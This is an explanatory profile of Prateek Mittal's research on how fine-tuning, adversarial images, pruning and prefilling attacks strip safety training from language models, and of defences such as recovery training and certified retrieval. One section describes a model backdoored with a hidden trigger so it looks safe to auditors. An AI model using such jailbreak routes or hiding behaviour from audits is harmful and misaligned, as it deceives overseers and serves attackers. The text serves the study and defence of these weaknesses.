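# Prateek Mittal on how fine-tuning and adversarial inputs undo the safety training of language models

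## Mittal's path from network security to language models

Prateek Mittal is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University who works on the security of the internet and of machine learning. He believes that the training that teaches language models to refuse harmful requests is shallow, so a little further training, or an input designed for the purpose, can undo it. "The safety mechanisms that should prevent harm are very fragile," he said (O'Regan, 2025, *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*). In papers with students and colleagues, he judges a safeguard by how well it withstands a determined attacker who knows it is there.

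A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine those probabilities and so the model's behaviour. Before release, developers usually add safety alignment, which is training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and it changes the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so people can fine-tune it without asking the developer.

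A jailbreak is any method that gets an aligned model to comply with requests that its training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to make a model misbehave, which researchers studied in image recognition long before chatbots were common. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. A safeguard may be adequate against someone who can only type into a chat window but useless against someone who has the model's weights, so the claim that a model is "safe" is vague without a threat model.

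### Tor and web certificates

Mittal came to language model safety from network security. He studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati, earned a doctorate at the University of Illinois under Nikita Borisov, and held a postdoctoral post at Berkeley with Dawn Song, according to Blavatnik Awards' *Prateek Mittal*, which profiles him as a 2025 finalist for the awards' national prize. Illinois ECE's *Prateek Mittal* (2024) dates the doctorate to 2012. He joined Princeton in 2013, according to Princeton Engineering's *Jamieson, Mittal named IEEE Fellows* (2026).

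His earlier work included attacks on Tor, an anonymous browsing tool that journalists and lawyers often rely on. Tor hides who is talking to whom, but its traffic still crosses the ordinary internet, and Mittal and his colleagues showed that someone who interferes with internet routing can threaten that anonymity. According to his page at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the research influenced Tor's design.

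The routing work led to his best-known result. A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate. A certification authority issues the certificate once the applicant shows control of the site's domain, usually by placing a random value from the authority there. The authority looks for the value over the internet, so an attacker who announces a false route can divert the check to their own machine, pass it, and receive a genuine certificate for someone else's site. Henry Birge-Lee, then an undergraduate working with Mittal and Jennifer Rexford, demonstrated this attack in 2017. It took less than a minute on a laptop and could target any website, according to Lyon (2024) in *Internet researchers reach beyond academia to close major security loophole*.

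The remedy is to check from several places on the internet at once, because a false route that captures traffic from one region often fails to capture it from others. Let's Encrypt, the largest certification authority, has worked with the Princeton team since 2018 (McClure, 2024, *Let’s Encrypt Continues Partnership with Princeton to Bolster Internet Security*) and began deploying the check in 2020. Making it a universal standard took longer. "We had to do the missionary work," Mittal said. In December 2022 the researchers performed the attack live at a meeting of encryption experts, and Ryan Dickson of Google Chrome told Lyon that nobody in the later negotiations dismissed the threat as unreal. The industry's standards body voted unanimously for the change, which took effect on 6 September 2024.

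This work won Mittal the 2023 Grace Murray Hopper Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a prize for a contribution made by the age of 35. The Blavatnik Awards profile dates the award to 2024, but Princeton Engineering's *Prateek Mittal wins ACM Grace Hopper Award* gives 2023, and ACM's own announcement (2024) confirms that it was the 2023 award, announced on 18 June 2024. By then authorities had used the technique to issue over 2.5 billion certificates to 350 million websites. The certificate project is the clearest case of Mittal doing what he called for in his statement for the Blavatnik Awards, where he wrote that researchers must "bridge the gap between fundamental research and real-world deployment".

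### Attacks on inputs and on training

Before the alignment papers, Mittal's machine-learning research covered attacks, defences with proofs, and studies of training data. The first attacks were on image classifiers. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) attacked the kind of software that reads road signs for self-driving cars. They considered both a "white-box" attacker, who knows the classifier's design and weights, and a "black-box" attacker, who has no access to the classifier and must use a substitute to design the altered sign.

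The team altered images of real traffic signs, company logos, and blank signs with coloured shapes. They printed the results as posters, fixed them to a pole and drove past with a camera behind the windscreen. They measured success as the share of video frames in which the software, having detected a sign, labelled it as the one the attacker had chosen. In the white-box test that share was 92.82% for the altered traffic signs, 96.51% for the blank signs and 52.50% for the logos. These figures come from two signs of each kind, which the researchers picked because they had done well in simulation. The researchers attacked only the camera software, and a real car has other sensors that might contradict it.

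Adversarial training, a defence that mixes adversarial examples into the classifier's training data, cut the success rate of altered traffic signs in digital tests from 54.34% to 2.53%. Altered logos still succeeded 11.42% of the time, because the defence had prepared the classifier for attacks that start from a traffic sign rather than a logo. Testing the defence only on altered traffic signs would have made the problem look nearly solved. Sitawarin and colleagues also printed signs on ridged plastic that shows one picture to a driver and another to a camera mounted at a different height. Adversarial training doesn't help against these signs, because the camera captures an ordinary sign.

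Other work attacked the training process instead of the input. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model. Each trains on private data and sends only the resulting change in weights to a server, which averages the changes. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave their attacker control of a single participant out of 10 or 100. In the main image experiment, the attacker wanted the shared model to label one particular sandal a sneaker and otherwise work normally. By enlarging its update to offset the averaging, the attacker got the model to mislabel the sandal with 100% confidence, while accuracy on the validation images stayed good.

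A server could have caught this first version, because the malicious update made the model worse when tested alone and differed statistically from the other updates. Bhagoji and colleagues then optimised the attack to pass both checks as well, and the revised update escaped detection in almost every round. Two averaging rules designed to tolerate misbehaving participants also failed to stop the attack. The experiments used small networks and simple datasets, but a model of any size can pass its ordinary tests and still contain the specific error an attacker wanted. Mittal's group has also studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in training that make a model misbehave, and how to detect inputs that contain those triggers.

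### Defences with proofs, and a limit

If each defence holds only until someone devises a better attack, one response is to prove that no attack of a given kind can succeed. Mittal's group did this for adversarial patches, which are small regions of an image, such as a sticker, whose pixels the attacker can set to any value. *PatchGuard* (2020) used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features, and then masked the suspicious ones. The defence therefore worked only with networks of that type. *PatchCleanser* (2021) masked the image itself, so it works with any classifier.

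PatchCleanser uses a set of masks large enough that at least one covers the patch wherever it sits. It classifies the image under each mask in turn and returns the label if all the results agree. If they disagree, it applies a second round of masks to the images with minority labels, and accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the result, whatever its pixels. This is because one of the first masks always hides the patch and yields the correct label, so the results can never all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label is rejected when a second mask hides the patch, whereas a correct one stays the same under every second mask.

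*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser correctly labels 83.9% of clean images on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For 62.1% of images, it also has a proof that the label stays correct against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The other 21.8% are labeled correctly when clean, but there is no proof that a patch would or would not cause an error. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images.

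In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) worked out how good any defence could be for two-class problems. Suppose an attacker can move an image by a distance of at most β. If a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 lie within 2β of each other, the attacker can shift both to the same midpoint, and any classifier must get one of them wrong. Pairing off as many such images as possible gives a minimum number of errors, because each pair produces at least one.

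Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, turns this into an exact limit. Let a pair score 0 if the attacker can merge it and 1 if not, and let C be the lowest average score over all ways of matching the two classes. If the classes are equally common, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is (1 − C)/2. The experiments used 2,000 images per class, so if the best matching had contained 500 mergeable pairs, C would have been 0.75 and the minimum error rate 12.5%.

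Networks that the researchers had trained for robustness fell short of the limit, and the gap grew with the attacker's budget. Robust training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 4.8 on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Yet an attacker would need a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce every possible classifier to guessing. The failure at 1.5 therefore seems to come from the training method rather than the task, which leaves room for better defences. The calculation covers only the sampled images of two classes and gives no method for building a better classifier.

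### What training data gives away, and what it is worth

Mittal has also studied the limits of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, which he wrote with the graduate student Changchang Liu and IBM's Supriyo Chakraborty, argues that the guarantee gives weaker protection when records depend on one another. If friends' records reveal much the same facts, deleting one person's record hides little, so the guarantee protects less than its users suppose, even though it remains mathematically true. Security measures can themselves weaken privacy, and the NUS page of Reza Shokri, a privacy researcher in Singapore, lists a paper on that subject by Liwei Song, Shokri and Mittal. The group also studies out-of-distribution detection, which tries to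 recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. Attacks with altered logos had exploited the gap between such inputs and the training data.

With Jiachen T. Wang, Mittal has worked on data valuation, which measures how much each training example contributes to a finished model. One such measure, the Shapley value from game theory, is the improvement an example brings when it joins the training set, averaged over every order in which the examples could have joined. Computing it directly requires training a model on every subset of the data, and even 20 examples have 1,048,576 subsets. *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, which Princeton University lists among Mittal's 2025 papers, replaces the repeated training with a single run. Another paper with Wang from the same year examines how an example's influence depends on when it is used in training.

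### The move to language models

The method behind the patch defences transfers almost directly to one problem with language models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from passages fetched by a search step, so a planted web page can corrupt the answer much as a sticker corrupts an image. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a threat model in which the attacker knows the defence, the weights and the user's question. The attacker can also write a limited number of the passages, usually one in ten in their tests, and place them at any rank. The researchers set this limit because they reason that an attacker can push a few pages up a search ranking but can hardly take over all the top results. If malicious passages outnumber the useful ones, even a careful human reader could not answer reliably.

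Their defence, RobustRAG, splits the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. One method counts keywords, with each group allowed to contribute a given word only once. Another pools the groups' probabilities for the next token, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, a single bad group can shift the total only by a limited amount. With that cap, they can calculate the worst answer any attacker within the limit could cause. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a proof of correctness for 38%. The undefended system answered 69% correctly and had no proof for any.

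Xiang and colleagues also tested the defence against two known kinds of attack, whose success rate fell from over 90% to roughly 10%. That makes the defence look much stronger than the 38% does. But the tests only measure the defence against those attacks, while the proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The researchers warn that testing with weak attacks has repeatedly produced false confidence in this field.

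Mittal's papers on safety alignment keep two of these habits by stating the threat model and assuming an attacker who adapts. The preference for guarantees over averages is harder to satisfy, because a proof about patches or passages relies on a limit to what the attacker controls, and someone who can rewrite a whole prompt or fine-tune the weights faces no such limit. The evidence for the group's remedy, safety training that extends past the first few words of a reply, therefore comes from testing it against a range of attacks. Mittal told O'Regan that this remedy is necessary but not sufficient.

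The other two central figures in the alignment work are Xiangyu Qi and Peter Henderson, an assistant professor of computer science and international affairs at Princeton. Qi was lead author of the 2025 paper on that remedy, and Henderson and Mittal led the project jointly. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Qi took his doctorate under Mittal and Henderson and now works at OpenAI on making language models robust, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Ruoxi Jia, who had written with Mittal on data valuation, and Tinghao Xie, who worked on backdoors, both joined the 2023 study of fine-tuning. Chong Xiang, who led the work on PatchCleanser and RobustRAG, had moved to NVIDIA by the time the RobustRAG paper appeared. Arjun Bhagoji, Mittal's most frequent co-author on the early attacks, was still publishing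 with him in 2025, on training classifiers to keep up with attackers who change their methods.

The group's recent work on retrieval includes *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which extends the certified approach to larger sets of documents and gives more weight to reliable sources. Tong Wu, Mittal and others also wrote a 2025 paper on models that act on text from several parties, as AI agents do. They build a ranking into the model that determines whose instructions take precedence.

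## The case that safety training is easily undone

The case that safety training is easily undone rests mostly on three papers that Mittal wrote with colleagues in 2023 and 2024. The researchers weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning the models, showing them altered images, and deleting a small part of their weights. All the models they tested date from 2023, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the case that this applies to today's models depends on later work by other groups, most of it on fine-tuning.

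### Fine-tuning with a handful of examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, asked whether a model still refuses harmful requests after a customer has fine-tuned it. Mittal and Henderson jointly advised the project. The attacker in their threat model controls only the training examples, because the company runs its standard fine-tuning procedure and keeps the weights private. A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service had this much control, and anyone with an open-weight model has at least as much. The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

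To measure safety, the researchers collected 330 requests that a model should refuse, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, such as malware and fraud. Meta's policy prohibited most of the same uses. Using the policy, the request and a scoring guide, GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the model had fully carried out the request. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5. The researchers left out tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions because the models mostly complied with such requests before any fine-tuning.

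Four authors graded 400 replies between them to check the judge. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced it to harmful or not harmful. A difference of a few points in the harmfulness rate therefore means little, but most of the changes they found were far larger.

| Data used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
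|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient identity (strongest run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a public instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each test gave the model different standing instructions.

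Qi and colleagues sorted these results into three levels of risk by how openly harmful the data is. At the first level, where the data is plainly harmful, training on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and the model then answered harmful requests on subjects the examples had not covered. Ten examples are too few to teach a model to write malware, commit fraud and harass people, so the model must already have had the knowledge, and safety training had only kept it from using it. The researchers concluded that alignment methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model". The attacked model also stayed useful. Training on 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored out of 10, only from 8.00 to 7.46.

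A company could screen customers' data for harmful content, so the next level uses data that contains none. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model takes on an identity that puts obedience first and carries out innocent tasks. No filter they tried flagged any of the ten, and neither did the GPT-4 judge. Yet fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%. The researchers had already given the original model the same identity as an instruction when it scored 0%, so the instruction alone did not get past the refusals.

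The last level involves no attacker. A customer might fine-tune a model on ordinary questions and answers, such as those in Alpaca and Dolly, to make it more helpful. The loss of safety was much smaller than at the other levels. It was also uneven, with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness.

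This last result has the weakest support of the three. After training on Alpaca, the Llama model complied with only 5.2% of the instructions in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. Training on Alpaca also cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's MT-Bench score from 8.00 to 6.68, a loss few customers would accept, so Alpaca is at best a stand-in for commercial fine-tuning.

### Remedies for a fine-tuning service

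The same team tried adding safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, to the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 10 to the obedient-identity data cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%, but adding 1,000 to Alpaca cut it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Safety examples helped in all three cases without fully restoring the original model's safety. Only a company that runs the training can require this step.

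Another option is to audit the model after fine-tuning and withhold it if it fails. Qi and colleagues used a backdoor to defeat such an audit. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests but to comply when the request included a hidden trigger. On the 330 requests, the harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% with it. The model would look almost as safe as the original to an auditor who does not know the trigger.

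The researchers also propose that licences for open-weight models require safety checks after fine-tuning, but concede that enforcing such terms against a hostile user would be difficult. They gave OpenAI their results before publication.

### One image against many refusals

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights can still change its input. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) studied models that accept pictures as well as text. A pixel's colour is a number, so an attacker with access to the weights can calculate how to adjust every pixel to make a chosen reply slightly more likely, then repeat the step thousands of times. Text can't be adjusted this gradually because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an attack on text has to swap whole tokens and test the result.

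Images also give an attacker more possible inputs to choose from than text does. In MiniGPT-4, one of the models tested, an image takes up the space of 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 possible images of that size, but only about 10^128 ways to fill 32 places from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

The researchers adjusted an image until it made the model likely to produce 66 sentences insulting one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They then paired the image with each of 40 harmful requests and judged ten replies to each request by hand. Compliance rose from 48.9% to 91.1% for requests for disinformation, and from 50.1% to 84.0% for requests about violence and crime. The 66 sentences dealt with neither subject, so the image had evidently weakened the model's refusals in general.

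But MiniGPT-4 already complied about half the time on those subjects when shown a harmless picture, so its safeguards were weak to begin with. LLaVA is a better test because the version tested was built on a Llama-2 model with much stronger safety training. On 1,225 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic replies from LLaVA rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

Those attacks required the target's weights. Qi and colleagues also tried images made for one model on another, and reported the best of four images for each pair. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate of toxic replies from 34.2% to 57.5%, but both models contain the same language model, Vicuna. The best image made for another model got toxic replies from LLaVA only 20.6% of the time. An attacker without the target's weights therefore gains something, but considerably less when the models are unalike.

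For comparison, the team ran a text attack with the same aim and number of tokens. It took about 12 times as much computation and did worse, reaching 68.9% on disinformation and lowering compliance on violence and crime to 24.0%. The team did not conclude that attacking through images is inherently easier, because they had no theoretical guarantee and better methods of searching through text might narrow the gap. Shortly after their paper first appeared, Andy Zou and colleagues released text attacks that worked across several models.

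Cleaning the image gave partial protection. The method adds random noise to blur the attacker's pattern, then restores a normal picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. When the attacker could set every pixel freely, cleaning cut MiniGPT-4's toxic replies from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, about the level without an attack. Cleaning worked less well on the most lightly altered image, where the rate fell from 53.6% to 37.5% with the best amount of noise and only to 49.8% with the worst. The authors expect that an attacker who knows about the cleaning could design around it, and someone running the model on their own computer would leave it out.

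The proofs behind defences such as PatchCleanser also do not carry over easily to language models. They assume a limit on what the attacker can change and a fixed list of possible labels, but a language model's replies are open-ended.

### Where refusals sit in the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the weights of two Llama-2 chat models to learn why refusals are so easy to remove. Mittal is one of the nine authors. Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang and Yangsibo Huang developed the core ideas, and Henderson and Mengdi Wang jointly advised the project. The team estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then isolated the weights that mattered only for refusal.

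These weights made up about 3% of the total. Without them, the smaller model complied with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. The researchers found a similar result when they broke each table of weights into simple components, called ranks, that add up to the whole table. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, accounted for much of the refusal behaviour.

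The experiment shows that refusal fails without a small, separable part of the model, but that 3% is not the whole of the model's safety. A model has to understand a request before refusing it, so refusal also relies on many of the weights that ordinary tasks need. When the team removed the weights that scored highest for refusal without sparing these shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%. The evidence comes from one family of models, and the test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even if the reply was useless.

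Freezing the weights that matter most for safety barely protected refusal during fine-tuning, even though refusal seems to depend on so few weights. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the smaller model complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 89% when the team froze the 67% of weights that mattered most for safety. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, which would explain why protecting that mechanism achieves little.

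The 94% is surprisingly high compared with the 2023 result, in which the same Llama model complied with only 5.2% of AdvBench requests after training on the full Alpaca dataset. Both teams used AdvBench and looked for refusal phrases, so the difference probably lies in how they trained and prompted the model. This suggests that the damage from harmless data depends heavily on those choices.

Later work has also questioned how separate safety is from a model's other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for directions of change in the weights that affect only safety, and found none. The directions that safety training had used most also made later training more effective, whether that training taught mathematics or harmful answers. When the researchers trained a model on a mathematics dataset mixed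 with harmful examples and then cancelled the part of the update along those directions, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

They did not repeat the 2024 method, which deliberately sets aside whatever ordinary tasks need, so both results may be right. But filtering out only the harmful part of an update looks unpromising as a defence. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a gentler approach, which constrains fine-tuning so that the internal patterns behind refusal keep their shape. On Llama-3.1-8B it preserved refusals much better than standard fine-tuning, but the model performed slightly worse on the customer's task.

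### Newer models and harmless data

Researchers have repeatedly found accidental loss of safety in newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, after removing any questions about safety, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, and every combination became substantially more harmful. In the widest case, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, moved the harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82. Small differences between defences tested on a single run are therefore hard to interpret.

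The same team then had the Llama model answer the training questions itself and fine-tuned it on those answers. Safety fell far less. The damage apparently comes mainly from content or style that is new to the model, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Fine-tuning a model for medicine often makes it less safe, but not always. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares two Qwen3 models with versions that developers had fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion, so the larger model was no better protected. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models less safe, but made UltraMedical consistently safer. *Benign Fine-Tuning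 Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning also weakens safety in models that take sound as input.

Researchers disagree about whether harmless fine-tuning has to make a model less safe. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame the loss of safety on poor training choices. With better choices, they cut harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to around 5% on Llama models, including Llama-2-7B, which the 2023 study also used. That study had found that more aggressive training did more damage. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, argue from theory that there is a limit to how much safety and new capability a developer can have together. Their lead author, Pin-Yu Chen, also worked on the 2023 study.

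The two positions are closer than they seem, because a trade-off can exist and still be small when the training is done well. Kim and colleagues' result weakens the claim that ordinary customers will inevitably undo a model's safety training. But it doesn't show that models are safe from attackers, who can choose the most damaging data and, with an open-weight model, the most damaging training method too.

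Deliberate attacks have also worked on larger models than those in Mittal's papers. Fraser and colleagues recount that one team removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, and that another got Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion weights to refuse only about 1% of unsafe instructions. They also describe emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 after a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code behaved badly on unrelated questions. This goes beyond the 2023 finding that fine-tuned models carried out harmful requests, because a narrow fault in the training data changed the model's behavior more broadly.

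The damage that fine-tuning does to safety training may be hard to repair. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset gave a reply that a judge scored at 95 for misalignment. Further training on harmless data brought the score down only to 55.

Researchers still don't agree on an explanation for any of this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations, including safety training that affects only the first tokens of a reply, the small regions that Wei and colleagues found, models' tendency to revert towards what they learned before safety training, and similarity between the customer's data and the data used for alignment.

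### What fine-tuning services check

In 2023 OpenAI screened the data that customers uploaded, but it missed all 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. When they separately tested OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged only 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the answers. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so better screening of openly harmful data was already possible.

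OpenAI had added further checks by June 2025. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, the model became safer, whereas the open-weight models had become less safe. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation. OpenAI also warned them that their account was generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in their test. The researchers could not tell from outside whether OpenAI had changed the training, filtered the replies or both.

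That is good news for customers with honest intentions, at least at one company. It is much weaker evidence about attackers, because Fraser and colleagues uploaded only harmless data, and the hidden trigger from 2023 was designed to pass this kind of evaluation.

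## Whether safety rests on the first few words of a reply

Mittal and his colleagues trace many of these failures to what they call shallow safety alignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), they argue that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's replies. Mittal told O'Regan in May 2025 that this idea had let the team "connect a range of possible attack strategies to one underlying concept".

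Their simplest illustration treats the probability of a harmful reply as the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0 but leaves the second at 1, the product is 0, and the model never gives the harmful reply when someone simply asks for it. But an attacker who can supply the first token bypasses the first factor, and the model then completes the reply with certainty. Deep safety alignment would keep the probability of continuing low no matter how much of the harmful reply was already there.

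### Where aligned and base models differ

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, one from Meta's Llama-2 family and one from Google's Gemma family, with their base models, which had no safety training. They gave each pair the same harmful answers and used KL divergence to measure how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed at every token. For each possible next token, KL divergence takes the natural logarithm of the chat model's probability divided by the base model's, then averages these values using the chat model's probabilities as weights. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave them 90% and 10% where the base model gave 10% and 90%, it would be about 1.76.

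The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. That fits the shallow account, but chat models also learn to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the comparison can't separate those changes from the effects of safety training.

A second experiment tested the effect of the opening words alone, using base models that had not been trained to refuse. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 test requests from the 2023 fine-tuning study. When the researchers made its replies begin with a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had been trained on enough ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had begun.

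Conversely, the aligned Llama-2 model went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time when its reply already began with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Researchers call supplying these opening tokens a prefilling attack.

Shallow alignment would also explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples from 2023 raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The aligned model had assigned very low probabilities to the openings of those answers, so the early tokens produced the largest errors and the largest corrections. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply.

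### Why ordinary training stops early

Developers usually begin safety training with example replies for the model to imitate. The example refusals refuse from the first word, and hardly any start with half a harmful answer before changing course. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow one.

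Young (2026) proves the point about reinforcement learning in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Young defines the harm horizon as the position in a reply after which further tokens cannot change how harmful the whole reply is. Suppose nine replies in ten open with a refusal and are harmless, while the tenth opens by complying and is harmful. The expected harm is 0.1 before the first token, then either 0 or 1 for the rest of the reply. Training favours tokens that lower the expected harm, and no token after the first can lower it.

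The training signal at each position is the covariance between the expected harm after a token and the direction the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. Beyond the horizon, the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero. More data or longer training would not help unless the training objective changed.

Real models only approximate this. With 40 harmful tokens in place, the aligned Llama-2 model still avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time, so its opening did not fully determine the outcome. Young also proves a weaker result for such cases, that the signal shrinks as a position's influence on harm shrinks.

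Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the cause to next-token prediction itself. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began. A base model can already predict most of a refusal from its first words, so it learns little from the later ones. Their proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain, but in the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and stayed well short of certainty. They regard this as support for a softer version of the assumption, since ordinary language offers many ways to say the same thing.

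### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' first remedy trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, a case that ordinary training leaves out. A recovery example consists of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal, and the model trains only on producing the refusal. The team used 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers. Meta's safety training was not public, so they applied the method to the finished Llama-2 chat model instead of training one from the start.

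| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

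The suffix attack uses a computer search to find a string of tokens that makes an agreeable opening likely when added to the request. The sampling attack changes how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities and retries until the model doesn't refuse. Recovery training helped most against harmful openings, which closely resemble the training examples. Nearly one in five suffix attacks still succeeded.

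The model lost little of its usefulness. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming barely changed. It also retained slightly more of its safety when the team fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe.

Young's mathematical analysis supports recovery training but also indicates a limit. In that analysis, a penalty for failing to recover adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a refusal. Adding 5 would raise a 1% chance of refusing to 60%, but would raise a 0.01% chance to only 1.5%. Far into a harmful answer, where a refusal is very unlikely, the penalty needed might be impractically large.

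### Protecting the first five tokens

The second remedy is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It lets the model learn from the data but limits how far its predictions for the first five tokens of a reply can move from the original model's.

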